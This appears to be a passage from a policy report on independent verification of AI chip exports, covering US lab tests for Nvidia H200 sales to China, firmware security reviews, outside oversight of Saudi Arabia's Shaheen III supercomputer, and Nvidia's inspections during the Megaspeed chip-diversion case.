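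The test may also help the US government collect a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales* explains that this detour allows the government to charge its 25% share of the sale as a tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also links the laboratory stop to the tariff. A competent lab in Taiwan could run the same tests, and the H200's main specifications were public well before the rule, so the lab mostly confirms specifications that nobody seriously disputed.

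The more serious doubts concern the buyers. New Matrix and Maginfra, two recently created Chinese firms, received US approval to assemble H200s into servers. New York Times reporters visited their listed addresses and found an unfinished shell at one and a locked room with a few empty desks at the other. Analysts linked both firms to groups on the US trade blacklist, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Even accurate lab tests of every chip bound for these companies would not have resolved these doubts.

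BIS checks buyers itself and doesn't require an independent review. It may lack the staff to do this well. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked Congress to increase the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669.

### Outside reviews of firmware

In its press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the tests as verifying "performance and security". The rule refers broadly to the chips' "technical capabilities and functions", but all four figures it lists for the lab measure performance. The rule contains no security standard, so a lab could apparently meet its requirements by certifying those figures without examining the firmware.

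The data-centre industry has its own scheme for reviewing security, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.), which the Open Compute Project (2023) announced in October 2023. The Open Compute Project is a non-profit through which operators of large data centres share hardware designs. The programme deals mainly with firmware. Malicious firmware can be harder to notice than a malicious application because it runs underneath the operating system. Operators used to duplicate one another's audits of the same device, and the programme is meant to let them share one.

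A device maker that joins the Open Compute Project's security review programme picks a reviewer from an approved list, according to the project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. The reviewer begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack the device and how. If the maker already has one, the reviewer checks that it is complete and fits the current design, according to a guide by the security consultancy NCC Group. The reviewer then examines the areas the programme prescribes and writes a short report, which appears beside the device on the project's online marketplace. When the firmware changes, the reviewer can evaluate the changes without starting again.

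Prospective reviewers assess themselves against the programme's criteria, and the project's staff and security leads decide whether to admit them. The security leads come from Google and Microsoft, so large buyers of hardware strongly influence the standard, as electronics companies do in the scheme that audits smelters. Google and Microsoft have more reason than those companies to want an honest result, because they would have to run an insecure device in their own data centres, whereas a bad mineral audit harms a militia's victims.

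The programme can cover accelerators. Around the launch, Microsoft named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a short audit report, for its MI300X accelerators. A buyer of Nvidia's H200 cannot draw any conclusions about that chip from AMD's prototype.

Microsoft also explains how these reviews fit with attestation. An attestation can identify the firmware a chip is running, but the operator who receives it may not know whether that firmware is any good. A review partly fills this gap because an outsider has examined that version. NCC Group describes the result only as an assurance that somebody carried out a review using a common, standardised approach, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the device is secure.

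### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit within earlier US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. That same month, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip. The suspicion arose from American calls for chips that can report their location, according to Telegraph India's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had backdoors.

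The following month, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the practice, that US officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought smugglers might divert to China. The trackers were typically in the packaging, not the chips, and Windows Central's *Nvidia's H20 AI GPUs in the spotlight* found no sign that Nvidia was involved. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products. The Reuters report did not cover the H20's circuits, but it gave Chinese officials an example of the US government adding something to a shipment without telling the buyer.

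State media then ran a campaign calling the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. When Washington allowed sales of the faster H200, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, began to require its approval for each purchase. It approved none for months, and Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

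Security was probably only part of the reason. Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese processors. It later let ByteDance and Tencent import thousands of H200s, and CNA cites a report that officials were prepared to allow limited purchases for training models while steering companies towards Chinese chips for running them. A government convinced that Nvidia's chips contained an American backdoor would be very unlikely to let its leading AI companies use them. But a cautious government that could not rule out a backdoor might also do roughly what Beijing did, keeping foreign chips out of state data centres while allowing some into private ones.

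### Why a lab can't rule out a hidden function

A lab can confirm an H200's speed by timing a known number of multiplications, and anyone with another H200 can repeat the test. A hidden function is harder to find because it may activate only when the chip receives a particular signal, which the lab doesn't know. If the signal is a secret 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and a lab testing a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

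Testing more chips doesn't help either, because the sampling formula applies only if the lab recognises a bad chip when it tests one. If every H20 had the same hidden circuit, p would be 100% and the first chip drawn would have it, but a test that couldn't detect the circuit's function in that chip wouldn't detect it in sixty.

A reviewer does better by reading the design. With the firmware's source code and the circuit plans, an expert can look for parts that have no good reason to be there. The reviewer still has to show that the finished chip matches the plans. An H200 has tens of billions of transistors, and a lab has to take the chip apart layer by layer to photograph them, which destroys the chip being checked.

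Firmware is easier to match to its source code, but the maker can replace it at any time after the review. Accelerators normally accept only updates that carry the maker's cryptographic signature. This keeps criminals out, but whoever holds the signing key could still add a function later, perhaps under a government's orders. An operator can refuse updates that nobody has reviewed, but known bugs then stay unfixed for longer.

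Finding a flaw may not settle an accusation that a chip contains a backdoor. An ordinary programming mistake can let an outsider take control of a device just as a deliberate backdoor can, and the two may look identical in the code. A reviewer who found such a flaw in the H20 could tell Nvidia to fix it but might be unable to tell Beijing whether it was deliberate.

Reviews are still useful because reviewers are good at finding ordinary bugs, which are probably a greater danger to most operators than secret circuits. A maker that expects outsiders to read its code also takes a bigger risk if it hides something there. A review can lower the probability of a backdoor but cannot rule one out, and a government that already distrusts the maker may find the remaining risk too high.

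### Whose lab each side would accept

The US and Chinese governments have little need to agree on a lab for measuring chip speed. The US government wants to confirm that a chip is no faster than declared, while a Chinese buyer worries that it might be slower and can test its speed when it arrives.

A buyer can't check for hidden functions as easily, and Beijing has little reason to trust a clean report from the kind of lab that the January rule describes. The lab is a third party to the sale, but China suspects the US government as well as Nvidia, and the US government can disqualify the lab without giving a reason.

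The US government would have equally good reasons to object to a Chinese lab. To review the chips properly, the lab would need source code and circuit plans that would be very useful to Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. If the lab found a weakness, it might tell China's security services before telling Nvidia, or not tell Nvidia at all.

A lab in a third country might be acceptable to both sides. It could keep the plans on its premises, let specialists from each side examine them there, and compare them with chips it drew at random from the stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia would have to trust the lab with its most valuable secrets, and the US government would have to let the plans leave the country. With hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting for import approval, Nvidia might think this worth the trouble if it believed security was Beijing's main reason for delaying approval.

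## The outside overseer of a Saudi supercomputer

The American consultancy Alvarez & Marsal says it oversees chips already running in part of Shaheen III, the supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The laboratory in the H200 rule, by contrast, finishes its work before the chips leave the United States. Alvarez & Marsal describes itself as the "Third-Party Security Consultant" at KAUST and says the US Commerce Department approved it for the job. This role may be the nearest thing yet to continuous third-party oversight of AI hardware. The firm's own paper, *Verifying the Stack* (2026), is the main public account of the role and also proposes making it a permanent part of US chip exports.

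Shaheen III has a partition of ordinary processors, which began operating in 2023, and a newer partition of GPUs. The newer one contains 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 "superchips", each joining an ordinary processor to an H100, the H200's predecessor. According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025), the American manufacturer HPE transferred ownership of the GPUs in October 2025, in full compliance with the conditions BIS had set in the export licence.

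### What the licence conditions cover

Neither KAUST nor BIS appears to have published the licence for the GPU partition. Alvarez & Marsal says the licence required controls on AI models, screening of end uses and rules on data, and that KAUST built these into its existing procedures.

The instructions for users show some of the results. According to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), users have a separate login and work through a virtual desktop, which shows them the screen of a computer inside the university's network. This presumably makes it harder to copy out data or a trained model. The storage is encrypted. The university also restricts access for users travelling in countries under a US arms embargo, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*. These countries include China, so a professor at a conference in Beijing may be unable to check on a job running on Shaheen III.

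KAUST has published much more about the older partition, which is also subject to US export controls. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) limits that partition to education and research in listed fields, including desalination, clean combustion, crops, climate, health and data science. The university forbids military, national security and intelligence work, as well as work on weapons and on rockets or drones that could deliver them. It checks users and their organisations against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several trade blacklists. Project leaders must report on their use of the partition at least every three months. The conditions for the GPU partition are probably at least as strict, because the newer US controls mainly target accelerators.

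KAUST accepted conditions like these long before the current concern about AI, and its written terms of use date back to October 2009. *KAUST Supercomputing Laboratory HPC Systems Terms & Conditions of Usage* (Orme, Winfer and Olchowik, 2024) contains the March 2024 version, which had a narrower list of fields, such as solar energy and Red Sea ecology, and also applied that list to a smaller cluster called Ibex. By October of that year, the university had added health, data science and economic development to the list for Shaheen III and opened Ibex to any research not forbidden by its own policies or the export rules. KAUST doesn't explain the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Washington had relaxed its conditions or the university had been interpreting them too narrowly.

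### How a research proposal gets time on the machine

Suppose a KAUST professor wants to use the supercomputer's GPUs to train a model that finds diseased wheat in satellite images. The published procedure covers the older partition, but the one for the GPUs is probably similar, since KAUST adapted its existing system for them.

The professor first fills in a form, KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025), giving the citizenship of every investigator and user and answering seven yes-or-no questions. These include whether the applicants have done research for military or intelligence purposes and whether they have accepted files marked as export-controlled. The applicants must also say how they will publish the results. Before a collaborator at another institution can propose anything, that institution must apply for access with a letter signed by a manager (KAUST, 2025).

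Staff of the supercomputing laboratory then check that the code runs well, and scientists in the same field judge the research. The Research Computing Allocation Committee, which reviews proposals monthly, makes the final decision. Small projects can skip most of this review. *Shaheen III Access* (Hadri, 2025) lists only the technical check by laboratory staff for a faculty member's first project or newly written code. These projects get up to 2 million core hours, equal to a little over two hours on the whole older partition. KAUST doesn't say whether the GPU partition has the same exemption.

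The university's lawyers are also involved. The duties in KAUST's job advertisement for an export compliance manager include screening Shaheen III users, reviewing proposals for export problems, tracking the licence conditions and keeping evidence of compliance. This is first-party checking, since the manager works for the university.

Alvarez & Marsal describes the role in general as "embedded from design through operations", with continuous monitoring and a duty to escalate problems. It doesn't say whether its staff at KAUST see a proposal before the committee decides, or whether they can block one. The timing matters because a consultant who first reads the wheat proposal three months after the decision can report that something went wrong but can't prevent it.

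Either way, most of the file would come from the professor. A model that finds sick wheat could be retrained on other pictures to find tanks, and the form would show this only if the professor disclosed it. The quarterly reports have the same weakness. The machine's job scheduler is better evidence because it can show which project ran a job, on how many GPUs and for how long. KAUST normally allows each user 64 GPUs and asks for a justification for more, so an unexplained large run should stand out. But the scheduler doesn't record what the pictures showed, so somebody has to look at the data to find out.

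### The consultancy's plan for other sites

Alvarez & Marsal wants other large sites to adopt a version of these controls, and sorts the dangers into four. Access risk is that the wrong people use the machine, including over the internet. Diversion risk covers chips that disappear on the way or later, and trained models that leave without permission. Use and output risk arises when approved people compute something forbidden. The firm's fourth category, verification risk, is that nobody independent keeps checking after the first audit. It proposes six groups of controls against these dangers:

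| Group of controls | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data centre and infrastructure | Biometric entry, separated networks |
| Customers and users | Identity checks before access, approval project by project |
| Personnel | Background checks, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| Ownership and foreign influence | Disclosure of the real owners, screening of foreign investors |
| Supply chain and equipment | Inventory by serial number from purchase to disposal, controls on trained models |
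| Monitoring and reporting | Continuous monitoring, escalation of problems, an independent verifier |

Some of these are much easier to check than others. KAUST's 2,800 superchips sit in seven cabinets in one computer centre. An inspector could compare their serial numbers with the purchase records, and would hardly need the remote location checks proposed for scattered chips. A thief would also have trouble using a stolen GH200 board, because HPE built it to fit its own liquid-cooled cabinets.

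Monitoring how the machine is used is the hard part, and Alvarez & Marsal calls the problem only partially solved. An overseer who reads the machine's inputs and outputs also reads the tenants' confidential data, which may breach data-protection law. Relying on measurements of the workload avoids this but gives the overseer a poorer idea of what the machine is computing. The firm also warns of "vicarious use", in which an approved customer runs a service for people whom nobody has screened. A university can limit this by approving projects one at a time, but a commercial cloud with thousands of customers would struggle to do the same.

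An outsider may be able to reproduce much of what a trained model can do by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, without stealing a file or a chip. AI agents that call other programs and agents also make it harder to trace who asked for what. Alvarez & Marsal treats both problems as unsolved.

Alvarez & Marsal estimates that a typical large programme starting from nothing would need about 12 to 36 months to reach "first verified production at scale". It puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of the programme's total cost of ownership, or $100 million to $900 million for a programme that costs $10 billion over its life. The largest expenses would be design, the outside consultant, and the capacity for oversight and reporting. The firm shows no calculation for either the time or the cost, and it would profit if operators found the price acceptable, so the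 estimates need confirmation from someone who pays for such work.

They are also hard to check against experience. KAUST had a head start, because its committee had been reviewing projects since 2009. Alvarez & Marsal acknowledges that KAUST and its other example, the Emirati company G42, had head-of-state support, years to design their systems, individually negotiated licences and constant advice. It expects the next operators to have less help, and thinks the main shortage will be of people who understand both export law and AI security.

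### G42 and the end of its licences

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, has a counterpart to the KAUST arrangement called the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls under which it operates its AI computers. Alvarez & Marsal says that G42 developed the environment with the US and Emirati governments and that it relies on automation, whereas KAUST relies more on committees. Alvarez & Marsal's authors also have an interest here, since they helped design and build the environment while working for another company.

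In 2025 the US government approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company. Each approval covers more than twelve times as many chips as KAUST has in its GPU partition, and the chips are of a newer generation. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", without specifying them. It said that BIS would monitor compliance, which is state inspection, and mentioned neither the Regulated Technology Environment nor an outside consultant.

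Alvarez & Marsal goes further, saying that BIS has referred to G42's framework as a model for future licence conditions. By the end, its paper calls the framework "the model" for the next generation of standards. The firm cites no BIS document for either statement. It may well be right, since BIS could have said so in a licence or a meeting. Until BIS confirms it, though, the endorsement rests on the word of people who worked on the system.

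BIS's most important public decision about G42 is a rule, in effect since 10 July 2026, that lets listed organisations in the United Arab Emirates receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the list includes G42 and its subsidiary Core42, several American AI companies, and the Emirati government, including its armed forces. Restrictions on particular end uses and end users still apply. But without a licence to attach conditions to, BIS has lost its simplest way of making G42 keep an overseer for new chips. Conditions on chips that G42 received earlier may still bind it.

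Under the rule, G42 and Core42 lose their place on the list if they have not become US companies by 10 April 2027. Becoming US companies would give BIS more legal power over the owner, which could make enforcement easier, but it would not show what the chips are computing.

According to Egan and colleagues' summary, BIS justified the rule by citing the Emirates' close military and commercial ties with the United States, including a technology agreement of May 2025. It didn't cite inspectors' findings at G42. Good oversight may still have helped: Alvarez & Marsal argues that each well-run site builds trust and makes the next approval quicker, and G42 did move from licensed to licence-free purchases. But another company deciding whether to pay for an overseer can't tell from the public record whether inspectors' findings influenced the rule.

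The rule applies only to the Emirates, so KAUST still depends on licences. The Saudi university, whose listed fields include crops and desalination, therefore has an outside overseer, while the Emirati armed forces can buy comparable chips without applying to BIS.

### How far to trust the overseer's account

To its credit, Alvarez & Marsal discloses its position at KAUST and its authors' earlier work for G42, and asks readers to weigh its analysis accordingly. It leaves accreditation, liability and conflicts of interest for others to settle. Even so, it claims on thin evidence that the approach "is already working".

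Much of that evidence consists of computer rankings. Shaheen III's GPU partition was the fastest machine in the Middle East in June 2026 and the 22nd fastest in the world. The ranking measures how quickly a computer solves a large set of equations, and 2,800 GH200s would do that about as quickly without an overseer. For G42, the firm cites the ranking of a cluster in Buffalo, New York. Chips that stay in New York don't need an export licence, so that ranking provides little evidence about the effect of licence conditions.

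Better evidence would be how many proposals KAUST refused on export grounds, how many users failed screening, how often the consultant escalated a problem, and whether anyone found a chip missing. Researchers could add how long they waited for access. Alvarez & Marsal reports none of these. Some details must stay secret for security, but a yearly count of refusals would be of little use to a smuggler. Without such figures, a lack of reported problems could mean that the controls work, that nobody tried to break them, or that problems were reported only to BIS and KAUST.

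The consultant's independence is also doubtful. Alvarez & Marsal wants the verifier involved from the design stage, so it would later be checking arrangements it had helped to design. The firm also counts the outside consultant among the operator's costs, so the operator would presumably pay. The consultant needs the Commerce Department's approval, which may make it stricter with KAUST but doesn't make it neutral between KAUST and Washington. Other firms would like the work. FTI Consulting's *Securing AI, HPC and Emerging Technologies* advertises custody checks, usage logs and tests for military end use. Competition might lower the price, but it could also help an operator find the most agreeable overseer.

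The KAUST arrangement can still be useful despite these problems. A consultant who can walk into the computer centre and read the access logs will probably notice things that BIS would miss from thousands of miles away. The university also has a reason to keep its files properly if it knows that someone outside will read them.

### Whose values the conditions express

The conditions settle some moral questions for scientists, who may not use the older partition to design missiles or to work for an intelligence service. Many people would agree with those bans. BIS evidently objects to particular armies and to losing control of the technology, rather than to all military use, since it allows the Emirati armed forces to have advanced chips without a licence. The bans mainly reflect American security policy, which KAUST accepted to get the machine.

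The rules on users follow the same policy. On the older partition, KAUST can admit Chinese and Russian organisations that aren't on a US blacklist. Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Syria are outside the permitted groups of countries, so a hydrologist at a university in Tehran would need specific American approval to join a desalination project. The practical argument for this is that officials can check people's passports but not their intentions, and that a government may force its scientists to share what they learn. Even so, the hydrologist loses access without having done anything wrong. KAUST also asks applicants on its form whether they have agreed to restrict their own projects by nationality.

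Applicants must explain how their work would serve Saudi Arabia's goals in health, the environment, energy and the economy, and KAUST invites them to mention any good publicity it might bring. The scientific reviewers also apply their own views of what is worth knowing. Under the published procedure, nobody is assigned to represent people whom the research might harm.

The published bans cover military, national security and intelligence work but not ordinary police work, and the permitted fields include large-scale data analysis. The committee could therefore approve a project to recognise faces in a crowd, unless it interpreted "national security" broadly. The GPU licence may be stricter, but if it isn't, Alvarez & Marsal would have no reason to mention the project. The firm says its approach builds respect for individual rights into the technology, but none of its six groups of controls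 includes a human-rights assessment.

Oversight also reduces researchers' privacy. Under the terms of March 2024, users of KAUST's machines agreed that the university could monitor and record their use and communications. If it detected possible illegal activity, it could pass the information to the authorities or to third parties without telling the users. The consultancy's scheme adds background checks and behaviour monitoring. Catching misuse of the chips requires some monitoring, but as long as the licence is secret, a doctoral student at KAUST can't know whether a consultant in Washington reads the records.

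## Megaspeed and inspections by the seller

Most buyers of Nvidia's chips have no outside overseer like the one at KAUST. Nvidia sometimes sends its own staff to inspect a customer's data centre, which is a second-party check. The best-known case is that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's data centres several times and said that all the chips were there, but customs records suggested there were 50,000 more than Nvidia had counted.

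### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed was the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until 2023. A Singaporean shell company bought it that November, and four days later Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. The shipments contained about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation, which US rules bar from China.

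The money may have an innocent explanation. Chinese companies could legally rent chips that stayed abroad, at least until BIS restricted such remote access in November 2026, and Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's customers. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a copy of a Reuters report, describes internal records that include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Deposits of that size could have paid for the hardware, and the records don't show any of it reaching China.

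Whether Megaspeed broke the law therefore depends largely on where the chips were, and an inspector can check that by counting them.

### The chips missing from Nvidia's count

Nvidia's staff catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Customs data showed 50,000 more. Nvidia had told the US government that the hardware was where it was supposed to be. Its inventory had left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but wouldn't say how many chips it found.

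Financial auditors distinguish between existence (whether everything on a list is really there) and completeness (whether the list includes everything it should). Nvidia's staff could have gone through the halls, found every chip on a list of 86,000, and still missed the 50,000 that weren't on it. Testing completeness requires a record that the inspector's own company didn't make, such as the customs data that Bloomberg's reporters used.

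Nvidia may have made an honest mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers. Megaspeed bought up to $2 billion worth through Aivres Systems, a US-based subsidiary of the Chinese company Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware. But Nvidia could have asked Aivres for its sales figures, and a seller that hopes for more orders has little reason to look for chips that might undermine a clean inspection result.

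A seller may also visit for reasons unrelated to diversion. Epoch AI quotes a news report about a broker, known only as William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

### The unopened boxes

BIS officials visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. According to a New York Times account relayed in the Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, some Nvidia hardware was still in its original boxes, and the officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after they left. They had no conclusive evidence, but they passed their concerns to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities and to Nvidia.

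In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's teams visited the Malaysian sites and reported no evidence of diversion, though some equipment was still in boxes. In June, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the teams inspect some of those boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*.

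Nvidia deserves some credit for giving up sales to its largest customer in Southeast Asia, but it didn't disclose the block until November 2026. In December 2025, six months after it stopped selling to the company, it was still saying publicly that its inspections had accounted for all the chips. Its staff may have seen inside the boxes by then, but a reader of that statement would hardly have guessed that the sales had stopped.

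Despite Nvidia's voluntary block, more than $800 million worth of its hardware reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to shipping records described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. Nvidia hasn't explained the shipments, and Teter says the block remains in place. The hardware may have come through resellers, because a refusal by Nvidia doesn't bind a server maker that already has the chips. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on global trade compliance, which is very few for tracking resellers on several continents.

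Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had a conflict of interest because of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive that Hendrix describes as undisclosed. Such a conflict makes an inspection less credible even if it influenced no one, since outsiders can't tell whether it did.

### Inspections by BIS

In an end-use check, BIS confirms that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. This is state inspection, and BIS can punish a company that obstructs it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that BIS has blacklisted companies for evasive or misleading behaviour during such checks.

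BIS officers have no general right to enter buildings in other countries, so they depend on the host government or on the company's consent. In June 2025 they checked Megaspeed together with Singaporean law-enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which summarises a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls" but does act against fraud and breaches of its own laws, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

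BIS also has few people for the work. It has 299 enforcement positions, and its head, Kessler, has asked Congress to more than double that number. Those positions cover far more than AI chips, and Nvidia's customers are spread around the world. A second visit to Megaspeed came nine months after the first, which may have been quick by BIS's standards but left plenty of time to move hardware.

Staffing doesn't explain everything that followed. Business Today relays a report that BIS employees were told to send requests involving Nvidia through Kessler after Teter contacted Kessler, and that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work in late 2025. According to the same report, Kessler later told staff to continue handling the case according to the rules. In their joint statement, published in November 2026 to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, the two departments say the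 Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 check. That could be a legitimate reason for BIS to hold back.

On 23 November 2026, 26 months after BIS first saw the boxes, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six companies linked to it to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will presume that it should refuse, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain why it took so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bridge Data Centres, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian computing hub, had already replaced Megaspeed with another tenant by April, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre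 unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer after US* (2026).

### What is known and what is disputed

Megaspeed's rapid purchases, Nvidia's block and the US blacklisting are established. Bloomberg's finding of a 50,000-chip gap is based on trade records. Nvidia replied that the chips were in warehouses but gave no number that anyone could check.

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the joint statement announced no charges. Adding a company to the Entity List requires only "reasonable cause to believe" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

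Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba said its subsidiary Apex, one of the other six companies, was listed by mistake and had never diverted controlled chips. Megaspeed has also said Singapore closed its investigation without taking action against the company, but Singapore's home affairs ministry says the investigation continues.

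At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had been found in data centres and at a data-centre project in Shanghai. She mocked Huang's earlier assurance that Nvidia had counted them all. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He added that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had not supplied restricted chips to any company that it believed to be a diverter.

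Huang's second statement could be true even if every missing chip is now in Shanghai, because it is about what Nvidia believed. A seller that learns less about its customers can make such a statement more easily. Senator Mike Rounds asked a more useful question: when had Nvidia told the Commerce Department that it was stopping sales? Huang said he didn't know the details.

### Super Micro and the size of the smuggling trade

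In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, $2.5 billion worth of chips allegedly went to an intermediary company. Prosecutors say servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. These claims have not yet been tested in court.

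The alleged deception was about who would use the servers. According to the indictment, the intermediary didn't have room to store or use all the servers it was buying, and brokers sent most of them on to China. An inspector who accepted the intermediary as the final user would have been misled, even after checking the invoices carefully. In other US cases, companies allegedly removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, so one visit is rarely enough.

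Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends.

The first estimate started with known allegations, discounted them for possible errors, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. If investigators notice a quarter of smuggled chips, each known chip represents four. The median was about 530,000 chips. The second estimate multiplied the probable number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which gave about 700,000.

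The share that investigators detect is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based its central value of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on the list of allegations. Epoch AI allows that none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have gone to China, so a proper count at Megaspeed would improve the estimate for China as a whole.

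Other evidence points to a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia. CNAS, a US security think tank, estimated in 2025 that smuggled chips made up about a tenth of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. These numbers are rough, but they are hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier claim that there was no evidence of any diversion.

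### Nvidia's new controls

In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren asked whether Nvidia's audit committee regarded diversion as a material risk. In November, Nvidia's board created a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Its three members are Nvidia directors, and the company's trade-compliance team now reports to it, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*. Nvidia didn't immediately tell Engadget whether the committee could stop a sale that compliance staff had flagged.

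On 30 November Nvidia announced a chief compliance officer role, which will report to the chief executive and the board. It said it was considering outside candidates and would keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for tracking chips.

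The committee and the compliance officer are first-party checks, even if the officer comes from another company and the committee consults independent experts. They could still do a lot of good, because a compliance officer who can go straight to the board is harder for a sales department to overrule. The visits to customers remain second-party checks.

The board's investigation comes closest to a third-party check. On 10 November, Nvidia's independent directors appointed Joon H. Kim, a lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and former acting US attorney, to run it, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Probe Gets An Outside Investigator*. Kim is independent of Nvidia's management, but he works for its directors, who can presumably decide how much of his report to publish. Nvidia said the investigation concerns reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, so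 even a thorough investigation could fail to establish where 50,000 chips are.

Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. According to the board, senior US officials had indicated that reinstating him would not endanger national security. It apparently didn't cite findings from Kim.

### What an independent inspector would have needed

An independent inspector would have had to start with a list of everything Megaspeed bought, including from resellers. Compiling it would have required access to sales records from Nvidia and Aivres, as well as customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. The inspector could then have matched serial numbers to sites, which would have prevented Megaspeed from showing the same server in two places.

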